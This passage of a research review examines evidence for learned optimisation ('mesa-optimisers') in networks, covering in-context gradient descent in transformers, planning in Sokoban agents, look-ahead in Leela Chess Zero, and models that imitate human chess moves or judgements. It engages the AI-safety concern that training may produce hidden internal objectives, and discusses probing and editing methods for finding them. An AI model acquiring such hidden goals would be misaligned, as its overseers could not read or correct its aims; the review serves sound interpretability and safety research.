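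The evidence is strongest for the simplest networks. In a network with one simplified attention layer, training produced almost exactly the parameters that had been set by hand to perform a step of gradient descent. Six-layer networks were harder to interpret, but von Oswald and colleagues could reproduce their behaviour using 16 numbers for each attention head instead of 3,200. Probes suggested that, besides repeating the gradient step, these networks transformed the inputs from layer to layer so that each step made more progress.

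In complete transformers, the first layer copied each item next to the one that followed it, producing the pairs that the gradient step needs. Probes could decode the next item more accurately from later layers and from longer inputs. Networks with three and seven layers also improved with longer inputs almost exactly as three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm did. The researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the networks, so the match is stronger evidence than a fitted curve would be, though less direct than the matching parameters in the one-layer case.

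Von Oswald and colleagues call what they found a mesa-optimiser and describe their work as a concrete toy model of the 2019 theory. Gradient descent counts as optimisation under the 2019 definition. But a layer that takes one step from a fixed starting point never compares two candidate rules, and it needs to calculate only a sum of products that equals the gradient of L, not L itself. Whether such a network "explicitly represents" its objective depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

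The objective is also narrow, since it concerns only the error in predicting numbers already in the input. Each new sequence brings new numbers to fit, and nothing outside the input affects the score. The agent in the 2019 maze example has a quite different objective, which is to reach red objects in its environment. So the result shows that ordinary training can produce an optimisation procedure that nobody wrote, but it gives little reason to expect goals about the world.

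Each sequence had its own W, so no network could minimise its loss by memorising one rule. This fits the argument from variety, but the researchers kept variety at its maximum throughout, so they couldn't tell whether networks trained with less variety would have learned a different method.

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied a network with one simplified attention layer and a simple family of rules. They assumed that certain parameters start out in a convenient pattern. They proved that training is then certain to find the gradient step if the numbers in the first item of each sequence are, roughly, balanced around zero, so that certain averages of their products cancel out. Independent numbers from a bell curve centred on zero meet this condition.

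When this condition holds, the trained network performs exactly one step of gradient descent, starting from a model that predicts zero. But when the first items are drawn from a normal distribution, the ratio of the network's prediction to the true value averages only one fifth, however long the input is. Training settles on a single step size as a compromise among all the sequences, and one step of that size doesn't go far enough. A network can therefore be an optimiser in this sense and still be bad at its task. The prediction does become exact in special cases, such as when the first item has only one nonzero number.

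Zheng and colleagues also examined a case where the condition fails because every sequence starts with a list of ones. They proved that the trained network then does not perform the plain gradient step, unless the experimenter blocks some of the parameter changes during training. In simulations, it appeared to learn a modified gradient step that rescales the data. Only the starting items differed from the other cases, and the hidden rule varied just as much. So the algorithm that training finds can depend on details of the data unrelated to the number of tasks.

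### From regression to language

Whether language models do anything like this is an open question. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) addresses it. Von Oswald and colleagues say that more work is needed outside their controlled setting. Their sequences consist of continuous quantities and lack the layered structure of language.

A rival explanation of in-context learning is that models use *induction heads*, which find earlier places in the input that resemble the current one and predict what came next there. For example, if a full name has appeared in a text, an induction head can predict the surname when the first name comes up again. This requires matching and copying, but not gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that such matching gets worse at their tasks as the items become longer lists of numbers, while fitting a rule does not. This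 is a reason to prefer gradient descent as the explanation for their own networks, but language repeats itself far more than random sequences do, so matching may work much better on language.

Another obstacle, Raventós and colleagues point out, is that nobody knows how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them. Without a count, we can't tell which side of a threshold a language model is on. These experiments also can't test Mikulik's suggestion about court judgements and fiction, because they use random weights and rules instead of anything a person would do.

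### Agents that learn while they act

Reinforcement learning can also produce a learning procedure inside a network. Suppose an agent gets several attempts at each maze, and the exit is in a different place in each new maze. It does best if it explores, remembers where it found the exit, and goes straight there on later attempts. Training over many mazes adjusts the agent's parameters to make this possible, but within any one maze the agent learns only through changes in its activations. Researchers call this *meta-reinforcement learning*, or RL².

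Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post from an AI safety company, argues that this is the normal result of reinforcement learning. It lists four conditions:

1. The agent's observations are related to its reward.
2. They are also related to its past actions.
3. The agent has some form of memory.
4. It trains on a distribution of tasks.

Most games and robotics environments meet the first two conditions. Many agents have internal memory, and one without it can sometimes store information in its surroundings, as a person might by marking a wall. The fourth condition seems the hardest to meet, but Conjecture argues that even a single maze is a distribution of tasks if the agent starts from random positions or chooses its actions partly at random.

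The post itself calls this last argument "somewhat pedantic", and it weakens the conclusion. In the toy model, variety favours search only if different situations need different policies. An agent that starts in different corners of one maze meets the fourth condition, but it can use the same stored map every time, so it has little reason to learn how to learn.

Another question, which Shah raised in his exchange with Demski, is whether adapting to a task amounts to optimising. Conjecture accepts that the boundary between learning and merely adapting is blurred. An agent that remembers the exit and walks to it might meet Shah's looser standard for a mesa-optimiser, but it wouldn't meet Hubinger's unless it carried out a search.

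Conjecture says the main concern is agents that learn to plan, not RL² itself. One reason it expects agents to learn to plan is work by Wang and colleagues (2018), which it cites as compelling evidence that the human prefrontal cortex, a region closely involved in planning, implements an RL² system. But brains differ from trained networks in many ways, and Conjecture itself treats the brain evidence as only a weak indication.

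It finds a mathematical argument more convincing. An agent trained in this way should come to choose an action a, given everything it has seen so far, h, with probability

P(a | h) = ∫ P(a | ψ, h) P(ψ | h) dψ

where ψ stands for the unknown facts about the present task, such as where the exit is. If the agent's experience makes it 70 per cent likely that the exit is to the left, and going towards the exit is always best, then the formula gives a 70 per cent chance of going left.

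An agent could approximate this average by imagining a few likely mazes, working out the best move in each, and combining the results. This would be a kind of planning. But Conjecture concedes that the agent might instead learn heuristics that estimate the whole average at once. The formula describes what the agent should do, but not how it would compute it. In 2023, Conjecture called the experimental evidence for learned planning in such agents "pretty weak" because it was all behavioural, and urged researchers to look inside the agents for a planning algorithm.

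## Networks trained on puzzles and board games

Researchers have since looked for such an algorithm most thoroughly in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Like chess, the game has fixed rules and many possible sequences of moves, and it doesn't require human judgement.

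Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind built the original agent and described it in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), published a few months before the paper on mesa-optimisation. They gave the agent no model of the rules and no planning procedure. Its network is a stack of three layers that runs three times before each move, so each decision follows nine layers of computation. Each layer's memory is a grid that holds a set of numbers for every square of the level and carries them over from one move to the next. Training rewarded the agent for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and penalised it slightly for every step.

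The table shows what share of new levels this agent and its rivals solved after a billion steps of training.

| Network | Planning structure built in | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| The recurrent agent | None | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep network without memory | None | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates possible futures | 84% |
| LSTM, with memory but no grid | None | 74% |
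| ATreeC | Tree of future states | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Repeated calculation of each square's value | 56% |

All three networks with planning built in did worse than a plain convolutional network. One of them, ATreeC, was designed by the same people as TreeQN, which Hubinger and colleagues gave as an example of internal search. Evidently, a planning structure that works well on one task can work poorly on another.

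Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, questioning whether a definition should exclude a network that copies a planner almost perfectly. The agent showed all three signs they looked for: coping with unfamiliar levels, learning from little data, and making good use of extra time. To test the last, they stopped it from moving for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. This improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent but did not help the simple LSTM.

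They also trained agents on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. When trained on 10,000, the full agent did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while a small version, with one layer that ran once per move, did 33.5 points worse. Larger networks were more likely to memorise in the regression experiments, but here the larger network relied less on memorising, perhaps because it also ran more steps of computation before each move.

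The agents trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set helps an agent progress from easier levels to harder ones, whereas an agent with few levels may never find solutions to the hard ones. The toy model doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that training can always tune a network to a small number of situations. In practice, training can fail to find such a tuning, just as it can fail to find search. These results also don't show whether fewer levels would have led to less planning, since the later studies of the agent's inner workings used networks trained on the large set.

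A deeper version of the agent solved 80 per cent of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes of computing. A hand-written tree search guided by a small network solved 94 per cent, but took ten hours.

### Reading the plan

Two groups looked for plans inside such agents at about the same time: Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, and Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Each group trained its own copy of the agent, then trained probes to predict, for every square, which way, if any, the agent would next push a box off it. The probe in the 2024 paper predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy.

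These predictions, drawn as arrows on the level, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues tracked the routes over the first few steps and saw them grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one, or reassigned a box to a different target.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent acted on these plans. They made 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They then edited the network's memory to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and to make the start of the long route point along it. After the edits, the agent walked the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases and pushed the box along the long route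 in 56 to 81 per cent, depending on which layer was edited. Random edits of similar size succeeded in at most about a third of cases.

The edits in the 2024 paper were made on difficult levels that nobody had designed for the purpose, and only 49 per cent of the edits to a box's direction had the intended effect. They tended to fail when the new direction would have trapped the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. Once they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

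### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the network's parameters. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, and 59 of these hold the plan. For example, a high number on a square in a "right" grid means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 grids had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37.

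The network builds and revises its plan as follows:

1. Activity appears in the plan grids on squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Learned connections copy this activity from each square to the next one in the same direction. Weaker connections start a turn, so a route goes straight on where it can.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a route that runs into them and erase it, which lets another route emerge.
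4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes, one going right and then down, the other down and then right. Both appeared at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had eliminated the other. When the researchers cut the connections through which the directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

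They conclude that mesa-optimisers which act in an environment do exist, and that this agent is one. The 2024 paper, which has several of the same authors, took the opposite view on search, though with low confidence. It found no sign that the network held several plans at once, and a probe for the value of each plan failed. The levels that needed the most extra time were also not those on which A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine the most positions. The change of view is therefore based on new evidence of competition between routes, which the earlier study had looked for and missed.

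Whether the agent meets the 2019 definition depends mainly on its objective. The agent represents alternative routes and chooses the stronger one. A route's strength depends partly on whether it is connected to a target and free of obstacles, so strength works somewhat like a score. But it doesn't reflect the route's length, even though training penalised every step. The agent still usually takes the shorter route, because that route's two ends meet sooner. If a route grew by one square at each end per round, for instance, a six-square route would be complete after three rounds and a ten-square route after five. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

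So the agent prefers short routes, but it doesn't represent that preference as part of an objective. A researcher who inferred its goals from the scores alone would miss the preference. The agent is still the best candidate so far for a learned optimiser whose objective concerns things in its surroundings rather than errors in predicting numbers. Its training task is very far from human work, which suggests that branching alone can be enough to produce a learned optimiser.

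### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though each step lowers its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such loops on medium-difficulty levels and argued that most of them give the network time to finish its plan.

Most loops began in the first five steps of a level. When a loop began, the network's plans scored 51 out of 100 for accuracy, against 68 at comparable moments elsewhere, and they improved about 60 per cent faster during the loop. Giving the network six free steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early loops. The researchers also trained new agents that could wait in place for a smaller penalty than moving, and these agents replaced much of their circling with waiting.

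The extra time prevents hasty moves. Six free steps raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. In the levels the agent solved only with the free steps, it had pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it played without them. More than 16 free steps made the results slightly worse.

Extra time could extend the plan only up to a point. After the researchers adapted the network to larger grids, it solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide but no wider, however long it ran. Of 484 published levels that were both taller and wider than its training levels, it solved 64. The 2025 paper suggests that activity along a long route was probably too weak to last, because strengthening the connections that extend a route by a factor of 1.4 stabilised longer routes and allowed the network to solve a level 40 squares wide. The network had learned a way of planning that works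 at the distances it met in training. Knutson and colleagues, whose work on recurrent networks in mazes the 2024 paper cites, argue that networks designed to reason for longer on harder problems generalise poorly and fail to implement correct algorithms.

### Chess without a built-in search

Hubinger and colleagues had guessed that a network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined the network inside Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess program based on a neural network. The full program uses Monte Carlo tree search, but they studied the network without it. The network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move in a single pass. It has 15 layers and reaches a rating of over 2600 on Lichess.

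In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play chess without an external search. Jenner and colleagues say it is similar in design and strength to the one they studied, and describe play at this level as arguably approaching that of a grandmaster. So good chess doesn't need a search outside the network. The result doesn't show whether the network searches internally, but Jenner and colleagues think it may have learned to look ahead too.

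For their own tests, the researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it could not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activity for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece goes to h4 until two moves later.

To check this, the researchers changed a detail of the position that affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activity for a single square from the altered position into Leela's processing of the original one. In a middle layer, copying the activity for the square of the third move typically lowered the correct move's probability by the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. The most influential of the unrelated squares had an average effect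 equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.

A single component of Leela often carries information from the square of the third move to that of the first. The component has 4,096 numbers for its connections between squares. Setting only the number for these two squares to zero did more damage than setting all the others to zero. In over a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent in the probability Leela gave the correct move. A probe could read the destination of the third move from Leela's activity with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained copy of the network.

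This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead, but Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this using puzzles with two promising lines to which Leela gave roughly equal chances. Disturbing the activity for the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. A search would behave this way, since an option becomes less attractive when its consequences look worse.

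Cruz also found traces of later moves, up to the seventh (the player's own fourth, since the count includes the opponent's replies), though these grew fainter with distance. The mechanism varied considerably with the type of position. The component that Jenner and colleagues had found was most active when checkmate was near, while another played a similar role in long sequences without checkmate. In some types of position, the squares of future moves hardly mattered. A textbook tree search would treat all these cases alike. Cruz could not say definitively whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns, and the network looks rather like the mixture of heuristics and search-like abilities that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* had predicted.

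Looking ahead doesn't always decide the move, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on puzzles whose solution Leela "forgets". It concludes that the look-ahead works normally there, but that learned priors, the preferences a network acquires in training, override it.

The 2019 guess has therefore held up in part. A strong network learned to look ahead and seems to weigh alternatives, which fits the co-author's suspicion that AlphaZero's network did some internal searching. But nobody has found anything in it like the large tree that a chess program explores. Leela's mechanisms are also specialised, which gives some support to the commenter who expected a big bundle of heuristics to be enough. One network that uses look-ahead on hard puzzles can't establish that good play *requires* an internal search, as the guess held, because another network might play as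 well without it.

Leela is a weaker test than the Sokoban agents because its network, unlike theirs, learned from the results of tree searches run by an earlier version of the program. This training rewarded the network for reaching the same conclusions as a search, which may favour look-ahead more than a reward for winning would.

### A fixed number of steps

If a step of reasoning depends on the result of another, the network has to carry it out in a later layer. A network can do many steps in parallel, as the Sokoban agent does when it extends several routes at once, but in a single pass it can't follow a chain of dependent steps longer than its number of layers. Leela has to choose its move within 15 layers. This limit may be one reason its look-ahead fades, though Cruz didn't test that explanation.

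Small networks can nonetheless learn a search-like procedure that fits into a single forward pass. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a transformer to find paths through small trees of connected points and worked out the algorithm it had learned. Jenner and colleagues cite this result as a sign that Leela might contain something similar. They add that chess is far more complex, and a method that works on a small tree may not work on a large one.

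The Sokoban agent gets around the limit because its memory lasts from one move to the next, and a loop of six steps gives it another 54 layers of computation. The ResNet in the table above can't store a half-finished plan between moves, which may be part of why it left four times as many levels unsolved.

Language models can get around their fixed number of layers by writing, because each pass can build on the text so far. If a model has 60 layers and writes 500 tokens (word fragments) before it answers, a chain of reasoning could run through as many as 30,000 layers, as long as the model writes down what later steps need. For a Sokoban level, it could write down a first push, find that this traps the second box, and start again with the other box. Bush and colleagues compare the plan revisions they saw in Sokoban with those of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly through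 reinforcement learning and sometimes corrects itself in its written reasoning.

### Does search in text count?

A language model that writes out several plans, assesses each one and picks the best is clearly searching, and this is arguably mesa-optimisation. The 2019 definition requires the search to be internal, and the text lies outside the network, but the network and its text work together as one system. It seems arbitrary to treat the Sokoban agent's memory as internal but not a language model's notes just because the memory returns to the network as numbers and the notes return as words.

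Where the procedure came from matters more. If a programmer has a model write a hundred answers and runs a separate program to select the best, the programmer has built the search, just as Leela's designers added a tree search to its network. If training led the model to list and compare options without anyone programming it to, the search is learned. It would still be learned if the model had picked up the habit from human writing, but the argument from closeness to human work would then explain it at least as well as the argument from variety.

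A model working through a Sokoban level in text usually takes its goal from the user's request and will take a different one from the next request. Like the network that predicts the moves of both the grandmaster and the parent who lets a child win, it may really search without having any lasting aim. Training could also give it aims that persist across requests, but its ability to search in text isn't evidence of this.

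Search that a language model writes out should be easier to study than search in a network's activations because anyone can read it, but the text may not show how the model chose. When the Sokoban agent walks in a circle, an observer sees only the walking, while the agent plans in its memory. A language model's text might likewise only give the network extra passes, while the model compares plans in its activations or doesn't compare them at all. Researchers can test for this by editing the text. If a model has written that plan B fails because a box blocks the corridor, they can change the sentence to say that the corridor is clear and let the model continue. If it still rejects plan B without finding another fault, the written comparison probably didn't determine its choice.

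## Models that predict or make human decisions, from chess moves to court rulings

Mikulik's argument is about tasks in which training rewards a model for matching people. The Sokoban agents learned to solve levels and Leela learned to choose strong moves, so neither tests the argument. Mikulik doubted only one of its five premises, that the best approximation to human output reproduces the reasoning behind that output. Chess is a way to examine this premise because people have played more than a billion games on Lichess alone, ratings measure each player's skill, and a researcher can add a tree search to a network or leave it out.

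### Predicting moves without search

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often several chess programs picked the same move as the person in positions from games between people. Stockfish, a conventional program that relies on tree search, matched 33 to 41 per cent of the moves. Programmers usually weaken such a program for beginners by reducing its search depth, but this didn't make it play more like a beginner. Stronger versions predicted players' moves better than weaker ones at almost every level. Leela, another chess program, did somewhat better than Stockfish, matching up to 46 per cent.

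The researchers then trained the network design behind AlphaZero to predict human moves instead of winning ones. They made nine versions, called Maia, and trained each on 12 million games between players of similar rating. The best version predicted just under 53 per cent of moves, and each version was most accurate for players rated close to those it had trained on. Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) studied human-machine teams, using Maia as a stand-in for the human. It found that Maia showed most of the human biases tested, such as a preference for captures and checks over quieter moves.

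Maia uses no tree search. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added a small one, with ten simulated continuations per move, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. People plan when they play chess, yet the network predicted their moves better without planning. This seems to count against Mikulik's premise, but the added search favoured strong moves, which most players often miss. A search might still help if it stayed closer to the moves people consider.

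### Search tied to human habits

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tested this on three of the Maia models. Their search combines the probability τ that Maia gives a move with an estimate Q of how well the move will turn out. It repeatedly explores the move with the highest

Q + c · τ · √N / (n + 1)

where n is how often the search has already explored that move, N is the total for all moves, and c sets how much human habit counts.

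In an invented example, the search has explored an obvious recapture 11 times and a surprising sacrifice 5 times. Maia gives the recapture a probability of 60 per cent and the sacrifice 5 per cent, but the sacrifice has a higher Q, at 0.4 against 0.1. If c is 1, the recapture scores 0.30 and the sacrifice 0.43, so the search explores the sacrifice next. If c is 5, the scores are 1.10 and 0.57, so it explores the recapture next. The search predicts the move it has explored most often.

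With 50 explorations per position and a suitable c, search improved all three models. Accuracy rose from 51.1 to 51.3 per cent for players rated about 1100, from 52.4 to 52.9 for those rated about 1500, and from 53.2 to 54.3 for those rated about 1900. With c at 0.5, all three models did worse than without search. The earlier test therefore probably found only harm because its search departed too far from human habits. Search also helped more at higher ratings, which fits the idea that stronger players plan more deeply.

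Maia's playing strength also suggests that it has learned more of what the players it was trained on do by intuition than of what they work out. Jacob and colleagues note that the version trained on players rated about 1900 is clearly weaker than those players, except in the fastest games, where people have little time to plan. With some settings, Maia combined with search beats Maia alone in over 90 per cent of games and still predicts human moves better.

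Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a larger network, Allie, on 91 million games. Allie predicts both a person's move and how long they will think about it, and its predicted times correlated with the real ones at about 0.70. It searches more continuations in positions where its predicted thinking time is longer. Adding this search raised overall accuracy in predicting moves only from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent, with an advantage for players rated 2300 and above. But against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed like a player rated 2136 without search and 2528 with it.

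Two more correct predictions per thousand thus accompanied a gain of almost 400 rating points. Most chess moves, like most prison sentences, may be routine enough to predict without much reasoning. A model can therefore match over half of people's moves and still lack much of what makes the best players strong, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it reasons as they do.

Better network design has also helped more than search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe Maia-3, which reached 57.1 per cent on Allie's test positions without any search and with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. Inside the network, they found features for familiar tactics, such as forks and pins. They call this analysis preliminary and leave for later research the question of how the network might plan.

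Maia-3 predicts the moves of the very best players less accurately. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, had Maia-3 propose 16 likely moves, had Stockfish evaluate them, and trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using these evaluations. For blitz games by players rated over 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. Carlson attributes the gain to search, based on a comparison with versions trained on the same data without Stockfish's evaluations.

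The improvement was tiny for players rated 2500 to 2800, but this is weak evidence of how much they calculate, because the system had no Stockfish evaluations for their blitz games, which made up most of the data. The result for the top players also needs some caution. Before filtering, at least three quarters of the data at that level came from computer players or from accounts that had broken Lichess's rules. Carlson removed the accounts Lichess had identified, but any undetected engine users would make Stockfish seem a better model of people than it is.

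The table gives the main figures, which come from different sets of games. Only figures in the same row are directly comparable, except that those for Allie and Maia-3 can be compared with each other because both models used the same test set.

| Model | Players | Without search | With search | Examined inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | Rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | No |
| Maia | Rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | No |
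| Allie | All levels | 55.7% | 55.9% | No |
| Maia-3 | All levels | 57.1% | Not tested | Yes, for chess features |
| Maia-3 with Stockfish | Rated over 3000 | 60.1% | 66.1% | No |

In all these systems, the search is a separate program outside the network. When adding search improves prediction, people's moves must depend partly on consequences that the network hadn't fully taken into account. When it makes little difference, the players may not have calculated much, or the network may already do some look-ahead internally, as Leela does. None of these studies tested Maia or Allie for internal look-ahead.

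### What a network represents when it imitates a beginner

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, examined the internal activity of Maia-2, an earlier network that was trained on 169 million games (*Maia-2*, 2024) and takes the players' ratings as part of its input. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. If the network imitated beginners by reproducing their reasoning, it might lose track of the threats that beginners overlook.

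Researchers trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, including threats to pieces and king safety, in a network that predicts the moves of players with a given rating. The probes averaged about 96 per cent accuracy, which hardly changed with the rating in the input. They then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its activity into a choice of move, to output the moves the network already predicted for strong players. For the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves on new positions from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent.

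Strengthening selected features inside the network, with no retraining, raised the share of best moves to 42.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent for random features. The network evidently contained much of the information needed for the best move while it was predicting a blunder.

This fits Yudkowsky's comparison of a good predictor to an actress. It also counts against the simplest version of Mikulik's premise, in which imitating a poor reasoner means working with only what that reasoner has. But a beginner may notice that a queen is under attack and still fail to save it, so equal awareness of threats doesn't necessarily mean different reasoning.

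The design of Maia-2 may also explain some of the result. One part of the network processes the board before the rating has any influence, so the information it extracts can't depend on the rating. Later parts may simply pass that information on. The 172 concepts describe the present position, and Jiao and colleagues didn't test whether Maia-2 considers future moves or compares moves against an objective.

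### Choices in psychology experiments

Chess players nearly all want to win, whereas participants in psychology experiments have many different tasks. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presents a language model of the same name, fine-tuned on people's choices in such experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) reports that the data covered over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, and that Centaur predicted people's choices better than the best specialised model for each task.

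Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a "foundation model of human cognition". Pirolli argues that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". He adds that its creators first called it a truly unified model of human cognition but toned down the claim in the version they published in 2025.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that the case for Centaur rests mainly on matching people's outputs, which can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. It says that Centaur's supporters assume functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. It argues that they need to defend this assumption if they want the predictions to support claims about cognition.

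The dispute over functionalism matters less for mesa-optimisation, because the 2019 definition depends on what algorithm a system runs, not whether it has a mind. The point about outputs does matter. Suppose people usually prefer a certain £50 to an even chance of £110. A model could predict this by weighing the money against the risk, or by having learned that people tend to choose certain gains in such questions. Its success on familiar questions wouldn't show which method it used.

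Using 160 experiments makes it harder for a model to succeed by memorising a single pattern, but a large model could have learned patterns for each kind of experiment. A better test would be to change the network's estimate of the risk and check whether its choice changes as a person's would.

Even if Centaur did weigh options, it might have no lasting objective, since its objective could come from each experiment's instructions, such as an instruction to earn as many points as possible.

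### Slow judgements and surface clues

Much of the chess data comes from fast games, and many psychology experiments require quick choices, but decisions such as sentencing a criminal take longer thought. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, set out to predict these slower judgements, and gave jurors' verdicts as an example. One of their reasons was AI safety. A system that decides everything as a person would might be safe, but only if it imitates people's careful decisions rather than their first reactions.

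The researchers collected about 25,000 judgements from over 800 people. Some questions asked for rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and others asked whether a political statement was true. For the estimates, people gave a probability within 15 seconds and then had up to four more minutes to revise it. For the political statements, they had longer and could search the web. The researchers then tried to predict people's final answers.

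One of the best methods pooled all the answers to a question, without using the question's content or the identity of the person answering. Its mean squared error on the estimates was 0.098, compared with 0.138 for always guessing 50 per cent. On political statements it did only slightly better than guessing, with an error of 0.123 against 0.137. A comparison method that was given the truth of each statement had an error of 0.112, so a system able to research the statements might have predicted people's answers better.

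The experiment gives little evidence about whether a model must deliberate to predict human deliberation. Evans and colleagues found that people's careful answers differed less from their quick ones than they had hoped, and that they couldn't separate differences between people from noise. They concluded that the dataset was seriously flawed. The regression that did well contains no hidden reasoning, and they didn't search their neural networks for any.

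Court rulings offer better examples of deliberation, but it is easy to test a program that predicts them badly. The input might be a few facts about the case, such as the offence and the name of the court, or whole documents. A program given the published judgment with only the final ruling removed has an unfair advantage, because the judge wrote the text after deciding. A judge who has decided to reject an appeal may describe its arguments more dismissively, and the program could use this tone to predict the ruling without assessing the arguments.

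A fair test would use only documents that existed before the ruling, from cases later than those in the training data. It would also need a baseline, because if a court rejects 70 per cent of appeals, a program that always predicts rejection will be right 70 per cent of the time. The most informative cases are those where predictions based on simple facts are wrong and the full program is right. Even then, success would show only that the program uses something beyond those facts, which could be the strength of the arguments or a subtler surface clue.

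### Language models as judges

A language model can also decide a case without training on a particular court's rulings. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in an international war crimes trial, taken from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was more or less sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent or departed from it.

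GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, and Posner and Saran call it "a formalist judge, not a human judge". Law students in the experiment responded the same way, while the judges were influenced by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like the judges by changing its instructions, but this did not work.

This result is weaker evidence about Mikulik's argument than it might seem, because GPT-4o is a general-purpose assistant and no stage of its training was mainly meant to reproduce these judges' decisions. It may have learned from written opinions how judges justify their rulings but not why they make them, though the experiment didn't test this.

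The comparison is also narrow. It used one fictional appeal, and the 31 judges were divided among four versions of it, about eight to each. Posner and Saran studied the model's decisions but not its internal activity.

In another exercise, a language model matched a human's judgments much more closely. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports that ChatGPT's grades for a contracts exam correlated very highly with Posner's, though he gave it little guidance. But two graders can agree for different reasons. If students who know the law also write longer answers, a grader who counted words would agree fairly well with one who assessed the arguments. One way to help tell them apart would be to add irrelevant paragraphs to the answers and see whether the grades rise.

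### How to look for an objective in a judgement model

None of these studies searched a model for an internal objective. Chess would be the easiest place to start, because Monroe and colleagues used the same basic design for Maia-3 and for a network that learned from Leela's search results. A researcher could train two such networks of equal size on the same positions, one to predict people's moves and the other to predict the moves Leela's search selects. The researcher could then alter each network's activations on the squares of later moves, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela.

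If both networks looked ahead, and the one trained on human moves looked further ahead when given a higher rating, that would be evidence that it had learned something about how people plan. If only the network trained on Leela's moves looked ahead, then predicting human moves evidently wouldn't require looking ahead, at least at the accuracy the human-trained network had reached. Neither result would show what objective the networks were using.

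For court rulings, it would help to begin with an artificial court whose aims the researcher knows. Suppose a simulated judge wants a sentence s that is close both to the number of years the offence deserves, d, and to the number that would protect the public, p. The judge minimises

(s − d)² + w(s − p)²

where w is the weight on protecting the public. The answer is s = (d + wp)/(1 + w). If d is 2 years and p is 6, the sentence is 4 years when w is 1 and 5 years when w is 3.

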